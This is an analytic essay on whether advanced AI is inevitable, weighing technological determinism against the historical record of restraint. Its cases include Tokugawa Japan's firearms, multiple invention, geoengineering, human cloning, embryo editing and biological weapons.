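# Is AI inevitable? Technological determinism and the historical record of restraint

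## Theory: what "inevitable" means and how competition could make it true

Many of the people who build, fund or fear advanced artificial intelligence believe that nobody can stop it, because if one company or country declines to build it, another will. This belief is a recent case of technological determinism, the view that technological change is largely autonomous and shapes society. Scholars have debated that view since at least the 1960s, mostly in relation to older technologies such as guns, bicycles and electricity grids. Their debate has produced a fairly precise account of how a technology could become inevitable and when it would not.

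"Inevitable" can mean that AI of a given capability will arrive eventually. It can mean that AI will arrive at about a fixed time, whatever anyone does to hurry or delay it. Or it can mean that AI will take a fixed form, with the same kinds of systems controlled by the same sorts of people or organizations and used for the same purposes. People who call AI inevitable seldom say which they mean, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

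A technology can be certain to arrive even if nobody can say when. In a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe remarked that it is hard to imagine nuclear power coming before coal power. But that order would be the same if nuclear power had arrived a century later. It can also be possible to predict when a technology will arrive without knowing what form it will take. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily under Moore's law that engineers could predict it years ahead, but they could not tell from that number alone whether the chips would go into telephones or missiles.

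The difference matters to anyone who hopes for restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or not to deploy a feasible technology, either temporarily or permanently. If AI is only bound to come eventually, restraint can still delay it by decades. If the date is fixed but the form is open, trying to delay AI is a waste of effort, and the useful work is in design, ownership and rules. There would be nothing left to decide only if the form were fixed too.

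### Determinists and constructivists

Hard determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that people have almost no choice but to adapt to it. Soft versions leave some choice, though using it usually means giving something up. The American critic Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", with humans as its cogs. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, a demand for whatever works best, under which people still choose, but are coerced.

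A later generation of historians and sociologists found all this too abstract. They studied in detail how particular technologies came about, and found people with interests and ideas, many dead ends, and rival visions of what the technology was for. Nobody at the start could have known that the bicycle would end up looking as it does. These studies gave rise to social constructivism, which holds that social groups, their interests and chance decide which technologies people make and what form they take. Constructivists also object on moral grounds that describing a technology as simply coming excuses those who are making it and discourages everyone else from imagining an alternative. Critics of the AI companies have since taken up this objection. Dotson (2015) examines the social causes of the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable, and extends that inquiry to Silicon Valley's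 talk of "permissionless innovation".

The constructivists largely won the argument, at least in their own journals. Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) reviewed 60 references, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on the social study of science and technology. Dafoe judged that the phrase had become mainly a critic's term, which scholars apply to other people's claims in order to dismiss them. The review describes opinion in one field and doesn't show whether determinism is true.

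Dafoe proposes to use "technological determinism" for a family of claims, some of them mild. "Technological politics" is the idea that people can pursue political goals through design. A standard example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. "Technological momentum" is the inertia of a system once people have invested in it. For example, a city that has spread out to suit the car is hard to adapt for walking. Neither idea is much help in predicting whether a technology will arrive, because technological politics presupposes a designer with choices to make, and momentum sets in only after somebody has built the system.

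The article's claim about arrival concerns long trends, and its main argument is about scale. Studies of a few workshops over a few years find choice and accident, while studies of whole civilisations over centuries find trends. Societies capture more energy, travel faster and build higher, and archaeologists who dig deeper generally find simpler societies. Dafoe argues that both kinds of study can be right at their own scale. Many free and quirky decisions can add up to a predictable trend if something filters the results, much as natural selection acting on random mutations produces well-adapted animals. On this view, constructivists are wrong to infer from the freedom of each decision that the combined outcome was also free.

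That reconciliation is persuasive, but it does not say which scale fits a given question. Whether humanity will ever build very capable AI looks like a question at the scale of civilisations, while whether a handful of companies and governments will build it within ten years is much closer to the scale of the workshop. The whole argument also depends on a filter existing, so the article has to supply one.

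### Military-economic adaptationism

In the theory Dafoe calls military-economic adaptationism, the filter is military and economic competition, which pushes societies towards whatever technology makes them stronger or richer. The theory depends on three conditions.

1. Groups compete with one another intensely, and keep doing so for a long time.
2. Technology makes new arrangements possible. An arrangement here is more than a device; it includes the army, firm or legal system that can put the device to use.
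3. Some of the new arrangements beat the old ones.

Suppose that all of this holds and that one group adopts a winning arrangement. Its neighbours may dislike the arrangement, and at first they can ignore it. But as the group grows stronger, it takes land, trade or people from them until they copy it or dwindle. Eventually every surviving group has the arrangement, including those that would have preferred a world without it. This outcome doesn't require anyone to want it, or technology to have a will of its own. An old reply to determinists is that technology only opens a door and doesn't make anyone walk through. Dafoe countered to 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

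Under this theory, a society has more choice where competition is weaker, so an isolated country or an unchallenged empire can keep habits that would ruin a state with dangerous neighbours. Competition also selects only for what affects strength or wealth. The theory therefore predicts that armies will acquire effective guns, but not how they will decorate them, which leaves much about the form of technology for constructivists to explain. Winning does not necessarily make people better off. Farming societies spread even though farming probably made the typical person less healthy for a very long stretch of history.

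The article places this theory inside a broader one, sociotechnical selectionism, in which societies and their tools vary and some variants win out over others. The outcome is close to determined when war and trade select among the variants, but when the tastes and bargaining of social groups do the selecting, societies and their tools develop as constructivists describe.

Dafoe argues that competition can push states to adopt a technology even though states rarely disappear for lack of one, because groups adapt before they are beaten. He calls this vicarious selection. Generals study other countries' defeats, and company directors read about rivals' profits. The pressure can therefore be constant even where destruction is rare, and it can bring change much faster than conquest would. But unlike selection by real defeat, vicarious selection depends on what leaders *believe* will win, and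 they can be wrong about the weapon, the rival or both. Two parties can end up in a race simply because each thinks the other is racing. The social origins of beliefs about inevitability, which interest Dotson, are then part of the mechanism.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe's leading example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 until the 1860s. In his account, Japan fought its civil wars with guns, then came under a single government, closed itself off and largely gave up firearms, which it could do because nobody was competing with it. Competition resumed in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships, and Japan hurriedly rearmed. If this is right, it is about as clear a demonstration as history offers that competition drives the adoption of technology, since the same society gave up a technology when competition ended and took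 it up again when competition resumed.

The wartime spread of guns in Japan is well established, but their effects are less clear. By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years, and by the invasion of Korea in 1592, units with firearms made up about 30% of the Japanese forces. Europe went through a similar military transformation in the same century, and Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, compares the two as a "virtual historical experiment" on whether gunpowder was responsible. Lorge (2012), in *Japan and the wars of unification*, argues that Japan's political and social development allowed its armies to use guns effectively, and that guns did not set off that development. This counts against hard determinism, but less against a theory in which the winner is a weapon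 combined with the organisation behind it.

The weak part of Dafoe's account is the claim that Japan gave up guns, which relies on Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, a professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Japanese historians have rejected this since the 1980s, and Enomoto (2018) sets out their evidence in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants held more than 1,000 guns and warriors held 200. On one mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836. After a large peasant rising in 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor promptly returned them.

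Farmers used these guns mainly against boar, deer and other animals that ate the crops. They seldom used them against people, partly because the penalties were harsh and partly because lords and villagers had an informal agreement not to shoot at each other. Samurai kept their guns too. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how firearms changed from weapons of war into tools for some owners and symbols of rank for others. Lords paraded them in processions and handed them down as heirlooms, and schools of marksmanship wrote scrolls on shooting.

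Japan kept its guns but, for the better part of two centuries, stopped developing them as weapons. In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama the only authorised centre of gun production and required its smiths to report orders to the government in Edo, now Tokyo. Later it paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not. Output in Sakai, another gunmaking town, peaked at 3,883 guns in 1653, well after Perrin's date for the end of the gun, but fell to five hundred at most by about 1700. Gun design also stood still. The Japanese had known since 1643 of the flintlock, which needs no burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it remained a curiosity.

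Historians disagree about why. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Conrad Totman, for whom guns simply went out of style when the wars ended, and Alexander Astroth, for whom the shogunate deliberately shut the industry down. The disagreement matters for the theory because Totman's explanation rests on the absence of competition, while Astroth's rests on a government's decision. The two are hard to separate, because the peace was also a policy. The shoguns made the regional lords spend alternate years in Edo, at ruinous expense, and keep their wives and heirs there as hostages. Lorge even says that the unifiers turned social development in the opposite direction from where the technology seemed to be driving it.

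The general restraint on guns survived despite continued rivalry and some cheating. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and ran a hidden gun works that produced weapons until the nineteenth century, according to MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism.

The pressure returned somewhat earlier than the story of Perry's ships suggests. Lecture slides by Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, date the introduction of Western gunnery to the aftermath of the Opium War of 1839–42, in which Britain defeated China. This closely matches vicarious selection, since some Japanese learned from a neighbour's defeat before Perry's squadron appeared. In 1855 the shogunate planned to manufacture 10,000 guns, and gunnery teachers under contract had made 8,000 by 1861.

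By this time the new weapons were far better than the old ones. Hoya reproduces a British trial in which soldiers fired at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. At 400 yards, ordinary muskets hit it with 9 of 200 shots and the new Minié rifles with 105. To use such rifles well, Japan had to replace feudal retinues with drilled infantry, which undermined the samurai as a class. The shogunate began that reform in the 1860s but lost the civil war of 1868–69 to domains that had carried it out more resolutely. National conscription followed in 1873.

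The Japanese example therefore still holds, in an altered form. Competition does seem to have governed the military development of the gun in Japan, and the revised history fits that explanation better, since firearms persisted where they were useful and stagnated where they were no longer decisive. But better guns arrived about two hundred years late, which shows how much delay was possible. The lag helped end the shogunate, yet Japan escaped colonisation and absorbed industrial technology quickly. Lorge attributes the escape to geography and economics, so another country that fell behind could not count on the same outcome.

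The article's other, smaller example concerns the form a technology takes. Britain entered the First World War with its electricity supply split among many small local systems, which suited British politics but wasted a good deal of power. The demands of war production pushed the country towards larger, connected systems. Here too the pressure left room for delay, as Parliament did not set up the board that built the national grid until 1926, eight years after the war ended.

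### How far the theory reaches

Dafoe himself limits the theory. Military competition has weakened. Great powers now rarely fight one another directly, and a state that falls behind in weaponry can usually expect to survive, unlike a Japanese warlord in 1570. Economic competition continues, but under regulation it is the least deterministic kind. A government can forbid a profitable product to every firm in its market, so that no firm loses by abstaining, and it can tax, subsidise or protect the losers. Competition between countries with different rules remains, and its strength varies by technology.

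The theory also predicts that a technology will spread if groups keep competing intensely, a condition that claims of inevitability tend to omit. Competition is partly political, and the Tokugawa ended it among some of the most warlike lords in the world. They did so by conquest and hostage-taking within one archipelago, which is hardly a template for relations between nuclear powers. Still, a determinist who relies on competition needs an argument that no agreement or authority could suspend it, and the theory doesn't provide one.

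Dafoe's last worry is that adaptationist explanations can turn into stories that fit any outcome. If a society adopts a technology, the technology must have been an advantage, and if it does not, competition must have been weak. Researchers can avoid this by measuring competition separately, before looking at what happened to the technology. Japan meets that standard reasonably well, because the long peace is documented independently of any claim about guns. But the example also shows the danger, because military-economic adaptationism explains a Japan that abandoned firearms just as neatly as the Japan recorded in the village gun registers, where farmers kept them.

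## Surveys across many technologies: inventions made twice and inventions left unmade

Japan is a single case, and a theory that fits it may not hold for technology in general, so other writers have surveyed many technologies. Some point to inventions that several people made independently, and conclude that technology follows a more or less fixed path. Others conclude that societies have a choice, because people have delayed or never built some technologies they could have had.

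### The argument for a fixed path

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a near-total technological determinism in *The future of AI is already written*. The three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay closes by inviting software engineers to apply. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the course of technology, so humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. In their view, people can change when a technology arrives, but not whether it arrives or what broad form it takes.

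The tech tree is the order of dependence among inventions, in which each needs earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes an attempt to chart the real tree, which so far includes over 1,550 technologies and 1,700 links between them. An invention can appear long after the ones it depends on. Hourglasses need blown glass, which people in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks. The chart's maker also says that nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

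The tree shows what an invention has to wait for, but not that the invention then follows. As evidence that it does, Barnett and colleagues use multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 the US patent office logged Alexander Graham Bell's telephone as the fifth filing of the day and Elisha Gray's nearly identical design as the thirty-ninth. The essay quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who held that such multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need "special explanation".

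The essay's other evidence is the resemblance between Spain and Mexico when Hernán Cortés landed in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and standing armies. This is much better evidence of independent invention than a pair of patents, since Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry research.

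AI research recently produced a case of duplicate discovery. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted the events that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If either company had stayed out of mathematics, the world would still have had a proof that day. But the two labs build similar systems and draw on the same published mathematics, so a chip shortage or a law that affected both could have delayed both proofs.

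When two people independently make the same invention, it shows that the invention did not depend on either of them, and so that a single scientist or company that abstains will usually change little. But no number of such cases can show what happens when a rule stops every potential inventor at once.

### How often people invent the same thing twice

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 multiples, discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person, in 1922, and Merton had 261 by 1961. The economist Matt Clancy objects that such lists have no denominator, because their compilers did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that do have one. Brian Potter later took about 190 major inventions from a Wikipedia timeline for *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) and searched the history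 of each for rivals.

| Sample | Sign of a multiple | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 scientists, 1966 | Someone else published first | About 2.5% | Clancy |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams were working on closely related proteins | 2.9% | Clancy |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Patent office had to decide who invented first | About 0.02% | Clancy |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Two or more successes or near-successes | 38% | Potter |

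Potter's share rises to 55% if it also includes serious attempts that failed and earlier descriptions of a workable idea. That is still well below the "almost all" that Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* reports for significant new technologies.

The enormous spread in the table probably reflects differences in importance. Structural biologists compete most over the proteins that promise the most citations, and inventors presumably do the same with problems that everybody wants solved. Clancy illustrates the effect with a simple calculation. If someone drops a project, and each year there is a fixed probability *p* that somebody else completes it, the probability that it remains undone after 20 years is (1 − *p*)^20. This is between 54% and 67% if *p* is 2–3%, but only 12% if *p* is 10%, Clancy's illustrative figure for an important idea. Clancy concludes that the main body of human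 knowledge is robust, but that its smaller parts could easily have developed differently.

Very capable AI looks like part of the trunk, because many well-funded teams want it and, on this evidence, the loss of any one of them would barely matter. Clancy's evidence from divided scientific communities suggests that the details are less fixed. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had done extensive work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody in America could help him with.

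Potter has since estimated how long inventions take to appear once they become possible, in an article that the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes at length. Potter had the AI model Claude estimate the earliest plausible date for each of 166 inventions. Of these, 64% appeared within 50 years of that date, and the delays grew shorter after 1900. But 30 inventions came more than a century late, including eight that came more than a thousand years late. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) takes the result to mean that most useful technologies appear quite quickly once they are possible.

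Potter admits that the dates are an AI's best guesses. The bigger problem is that the sample contains only things that somebody eventually invented. It leaves out any useful machine that has been possible since 1900 but that nobody has built, so it can understate how long possible inventions go unmade.

### Replies to the Mechanize essay

Critics of the essay have mostly disputed its history, but much of their evidence concerns the use or effects of a technology more than its arrival. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply published by the Cosmos Institute, starts with the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues count among the inventions that separate civilisations share. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but had no carts or wagons, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians attribute the lack of carts to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that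 people can push a cart themselves. Since Mesoamericans invented the wheel but made little use of it, the example is evidence against inevitable deployment, not against inevitable invention.

Drago's other examples concern timing. Builders lost the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Governments subsidised renewable energy before it could compete with fossil fuels, which made it competitive sooner. Barnett and colleagues can accept both examples, since they grant that people can change when a technology arrives. But for anyone living through it, a delay of two thousand years is the same as never. The renewable subsidies also made it cheaper to give up coal, because they helped create a substitute, meaning a technology that does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost.

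Other critics point to small events with large consequences. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war. Movable type existed in China centuries before Gutenberg, but it transformed Europe far more, partly because European printers needed far fewer characters. These examples are good reasons to doubt that a technology's effects are fixed, but they don't show that its arrival can be avoided, because the missiles and the type already existed.

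One reply does address that claim. The essay extrapolates from societies that coordinated badly, but humanity might learn to coordinate better and could then choose which technologies to develop. Dafoe's theory leaves the same gap, since competition constrains societies only while it lasts. But the reply rests more on hope than on historical evidence, and one sceptic objected that such a change could take a century or more, while the problem of AI is a matter of decades.

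Drago also remarks that people who truly thought full automation inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This objection is weak, because Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation, and people can reasonably try to hasten something they think is inevitable. The charge that their thesis is unfalsifiable is more serious. Partway through the essay, they narrow it to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". If nobody builds a technology, a defender can always say that its advantage was too small or that more time must pass. Dafoe had the same worry about adaptationist explanations in general. To support the narrower claim, the essay lists controls that failed, including Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting machinery and America's restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. The encryption controls collapsed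 within five years. But a list of failures cannot show that controls always fail, and other people have listed successes.

### Technologies that people delayed or left alone

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten areas where Grace guesses that concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed a technology with substantial economic value. They include human cloning, nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, recreational drugs and much research on people. Grace found that data-protection and ethics rules accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of running one innocuous survey.

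The entry where restraint appears to have done the most harm is a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. By Grace's account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If so, a regulator held back potentially life-saving research for about three decades with no treaty and hardly any public argument. How many of these deaths, if any, resulted from the ban depends on whether a vaccine would have worked and how soon it would have been ready. The FDA governs only American trials, so a full account would also have to cover why no other country produced a vaccine in those years.

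Some inventions came late even though nobody opposed them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace takes this delay as evidence that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. The case is good evidence about timing, and it fits Potter's finding that medical inventions had the longest waits, but penicillin was still developed.

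The longest list is by Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, who put it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which need further investigation. *Paths Untaken*, Maas's 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, discusses a selection of them and sorts long delays by their apparent cause.

- People overlooked an easy improvement. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
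- The law was unclear. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
- Buyers had other tastes. Electric cars held as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost it, on this account because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring.
- Governments or officials stood in the way, through deliberate policy or through infighting.
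- Earlier investments drew money and attention elsewhere. Early neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI, may have lost decades to a rival approach that had captured the field's attention and funding.

Maas also lists projects that their sponsors deliberately dropped. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima was never built. The United States gave up a scheme to improve its radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit, and a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. The list needs to be read with care, because one country's decision to stop can be real restraint without affecting whether the world gets the technology. The internet was developed elsewhere despite the cancellation of OGAS.

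A list this long is also hard to check. Maas's example of government policy is a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which the village gun registers contradict. A commenter on the essay also doubted the electric car example, and thought weak batteries were a far more likely reason than masculinity for drivers to reject the cars, given that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If the commenter is right, drivers rejected an inferior car, and the case is not evidence of restraint.

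Maas expects the opposite error to be more common. People remember the weapons that states built, while abandoned plans end up in footnotes or leave no record at all. When historians do find such a plan, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build the weapon. Verfassungsblog's essay accepts that this was sometimes true, but identifies a few cases in which risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have been decisive. This is a plausible reason to think the list is too short, but it doesn't show by how much.

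### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has looked at fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that an actor could have profited from but left alone because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. This definition excludes unprofitable technologies and ones that people overlooked, such as the flying shuttle.

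One case study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), concerns geoengineering, in particular injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. It puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country has tried it. Until 2006 a taboo kept scientists from publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a respected journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Researchers tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, which made funding scarce, and environmental groups lobbied against each experiment, working with indigenous groups where they could. Governments won't deploy the technology without evidence that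 it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence.

The value the world has given up is less certain than the headline figure in the trillions suggests. The Royal Society (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025) finds robust evidence that globally coordinated deployment could lower temperatures, but it would mask only part of climate change. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies, which would make preventing it less beneficial. No single actor could collect the whole global benefit, either. AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the headline figure. Sea walls would cost a coastal city no more than geoengineering would.

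Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, raise the same difficulty. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using them against Covid-19 lost $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study in which early challenge trials would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. At ten years of life lost per death, that would be roughly 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, so the two estimates overlap. Rosenheck's *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (2022) recounts three major efforts to set up such trials in 2020 and 2021. The British programme, however, began only in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

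The danger to volunteers does not seem to fully explain the reluctance to run challenge trials. IFP, an American think tank, cites a review of such trials from 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants, though nobody could be sure in 2020 that trials with a new virus would be as safe. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts more weight on incentives. An ethics board that approves a trial gets the blame if a volunteer dies and little credit if the trial saves thousands of strangers. It is less clear that drug companies had any incentive to run the trials, because demand for vaccines was not changing fast and a company that started selling two months earlier might have earned little more. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. The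 vaccines were also developed anyway, though more slowly.

### What an unbiased sample would need

Potter and Merton could count only what somebody had invented, so their data leave out any technology that everyone successfully renounced. Grace, Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that people were tempted to develop and did. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming and asking around, and then studies the promising ones. Even 160 sound cases would be hard to interpret without knowing how many feasible and valuable technologies people had faced. Restraint would be normal if the total were 200 and rare if it were 50,000.

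A researcher could get a better sample by picking a past year, say 1950, collecting the technologies that engineers, patent applicants and defence ministries were then proposing, and drawing a few hundred at random. Using only documents from the time, experts would judge whether each one was feasible, what it would have been worth and to whom, and how hard its likely users were competing. The researcher would then find out which ones arrived and when, and investigate why the others did not. This would measure how often restraint succeeds, and would show whether it fails more often where the advantage is large and the competition fierce, as both Dafoe and the Mechanize essay predict.

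Such a survey would still miss secret programmes and ideas that a taboo kept off paper, as one largely did with geoengineering before 2006. Whether something nobody built was feasible would also remain a matter of judgement. Teller's giant bomb might have worked, but nobody could have known for certain without building one.

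## Case histories: human cloning, biological weapons, nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Nobody has carried out such a survey, so the best evidence about restraint comes from a few well-documented cases. The four that come up most often in arguments about AI are human cloning, biological weapons, nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues discuss all but biological weapons. They regard nuclear weapons as the true test because they consider cloning too slow to pay off and nuclear power too easy to replace.

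### Human cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within days, a member of Congress introduced a bill against human cloning, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The Council of Europe adopted a ban in 1998. More governments acted after the Raelian cult and the Italian doctor Severino Antinori announced plans to clone people, as *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (2021) recounts. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* reported estimates that, without intervention, a human clone might be born immediately or within five or ten years. The Raelians claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence, and there is still no verified human clone.

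The legal barriers are patchier than that outcome suggests. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding Declaration on Human Cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). Progress Educational Trust reported that member states agreed that cloning babies was wrong but disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and that Britain and others said the vote would not affect their research. The US Congress never passed any of its cloning bills, although Pew Charitable Trusts counted twelve states with their own cloning laws in the mid-2000s. China relied on ministerial rules. *Variations and voids*, a comparison of national regulations, lists those rules as prohibiting cloned babies and allowing research. Many governments therefore gave up cloning babies, which few people wanted, and still allowed embryo cloning for research that might lead to treatments.

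Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a counterexample to their thesis, but they argue that it would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This argument is convincing for states. A government that cloned its best physicists would have to raise and educate the children, who might not take an interest in physics. Rival states would feel no pressure for at least 25 years.

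The objection is weaker for private customers. A couple would have a cloned baby in nine months, and the clinic would be paid. Companies already clone dogs and horses for paying owners, so some private demand for cloning exists. But the human market would probably be small, and the procedure would be dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method only in 2018. Human cloning may therefore have been practical for even less time than Barnett and colleagues allow. The case shows that law and revulsion can suppress a small, risky business, but it is poor evidence that they could suppress a technology with large and rapid rewards.

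Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change, is a harder test because more parents might want it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He served three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. One small team broke a worldwide taboo, but the punishment and condemnation from other scientists seem to have discouraged imitators, and nobody else has announced such a birth.

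That restraint is now under commercial pressure. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (June 2025) described Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company raising money to edit embryos. Two months later the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about a company with the same aim, which Tie had deliberately named Manhattan Project. That company has since closed, and Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. American rules prohibit editing embryos that could become babies, but the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes the practice, says Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get round them.

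In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy companies and scientists called for a ten-year global moratorium. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) proposes enforcing it by strengthening legal bans, denying money and academic credit to anyone who breaks them, and restricting access to equipment. The same groups repeated the call that November in response to the new companies. Smith and Hunt (2026) renewed it in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions.

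Much of this case depends on the present state of the technology. In June 2026 Chemical & Engineering News reported that base editing, a newer method, fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others. If a later method avoids that problem, the safety argument will weaken. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan already argue that ways of reversing an edit undermine the traditional prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers* (2026). In a report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist also describes hearing from scientists who privately favour embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so. Scientists may therefore hold the norm less firmly than their public agreement suggests, and a ten-year moratorium is in any case a delay.

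### Biological weapons

Biological weapons were feasible by the Second World War, when the Japanese army spread plague in China. The United States and the Soviet Union built arsenals afterwards. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the American arsenal, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research.

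The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally in charge of the treaty, and it broke the treaty from the start. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted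 to it in 1992. AI Impacts considers the programme the best example of a government secretly doing what most people think is unethical.

One explanation for the American restraint is that biological weapons had little military use. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable way to threaten mass killing and so a substitute in the Mechanize essay's terms. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that if anyone attacked the country with germs, it would reply with nuclear weapons.

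The other explanation is the norm against biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol had banned their use in war since 1925, and by 1969 protests over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had made the subject embarrassing for the US government. The norm also helps explain why the Soviet government hid its programme, even though secrecy made the weapons of little use as a deterrent.

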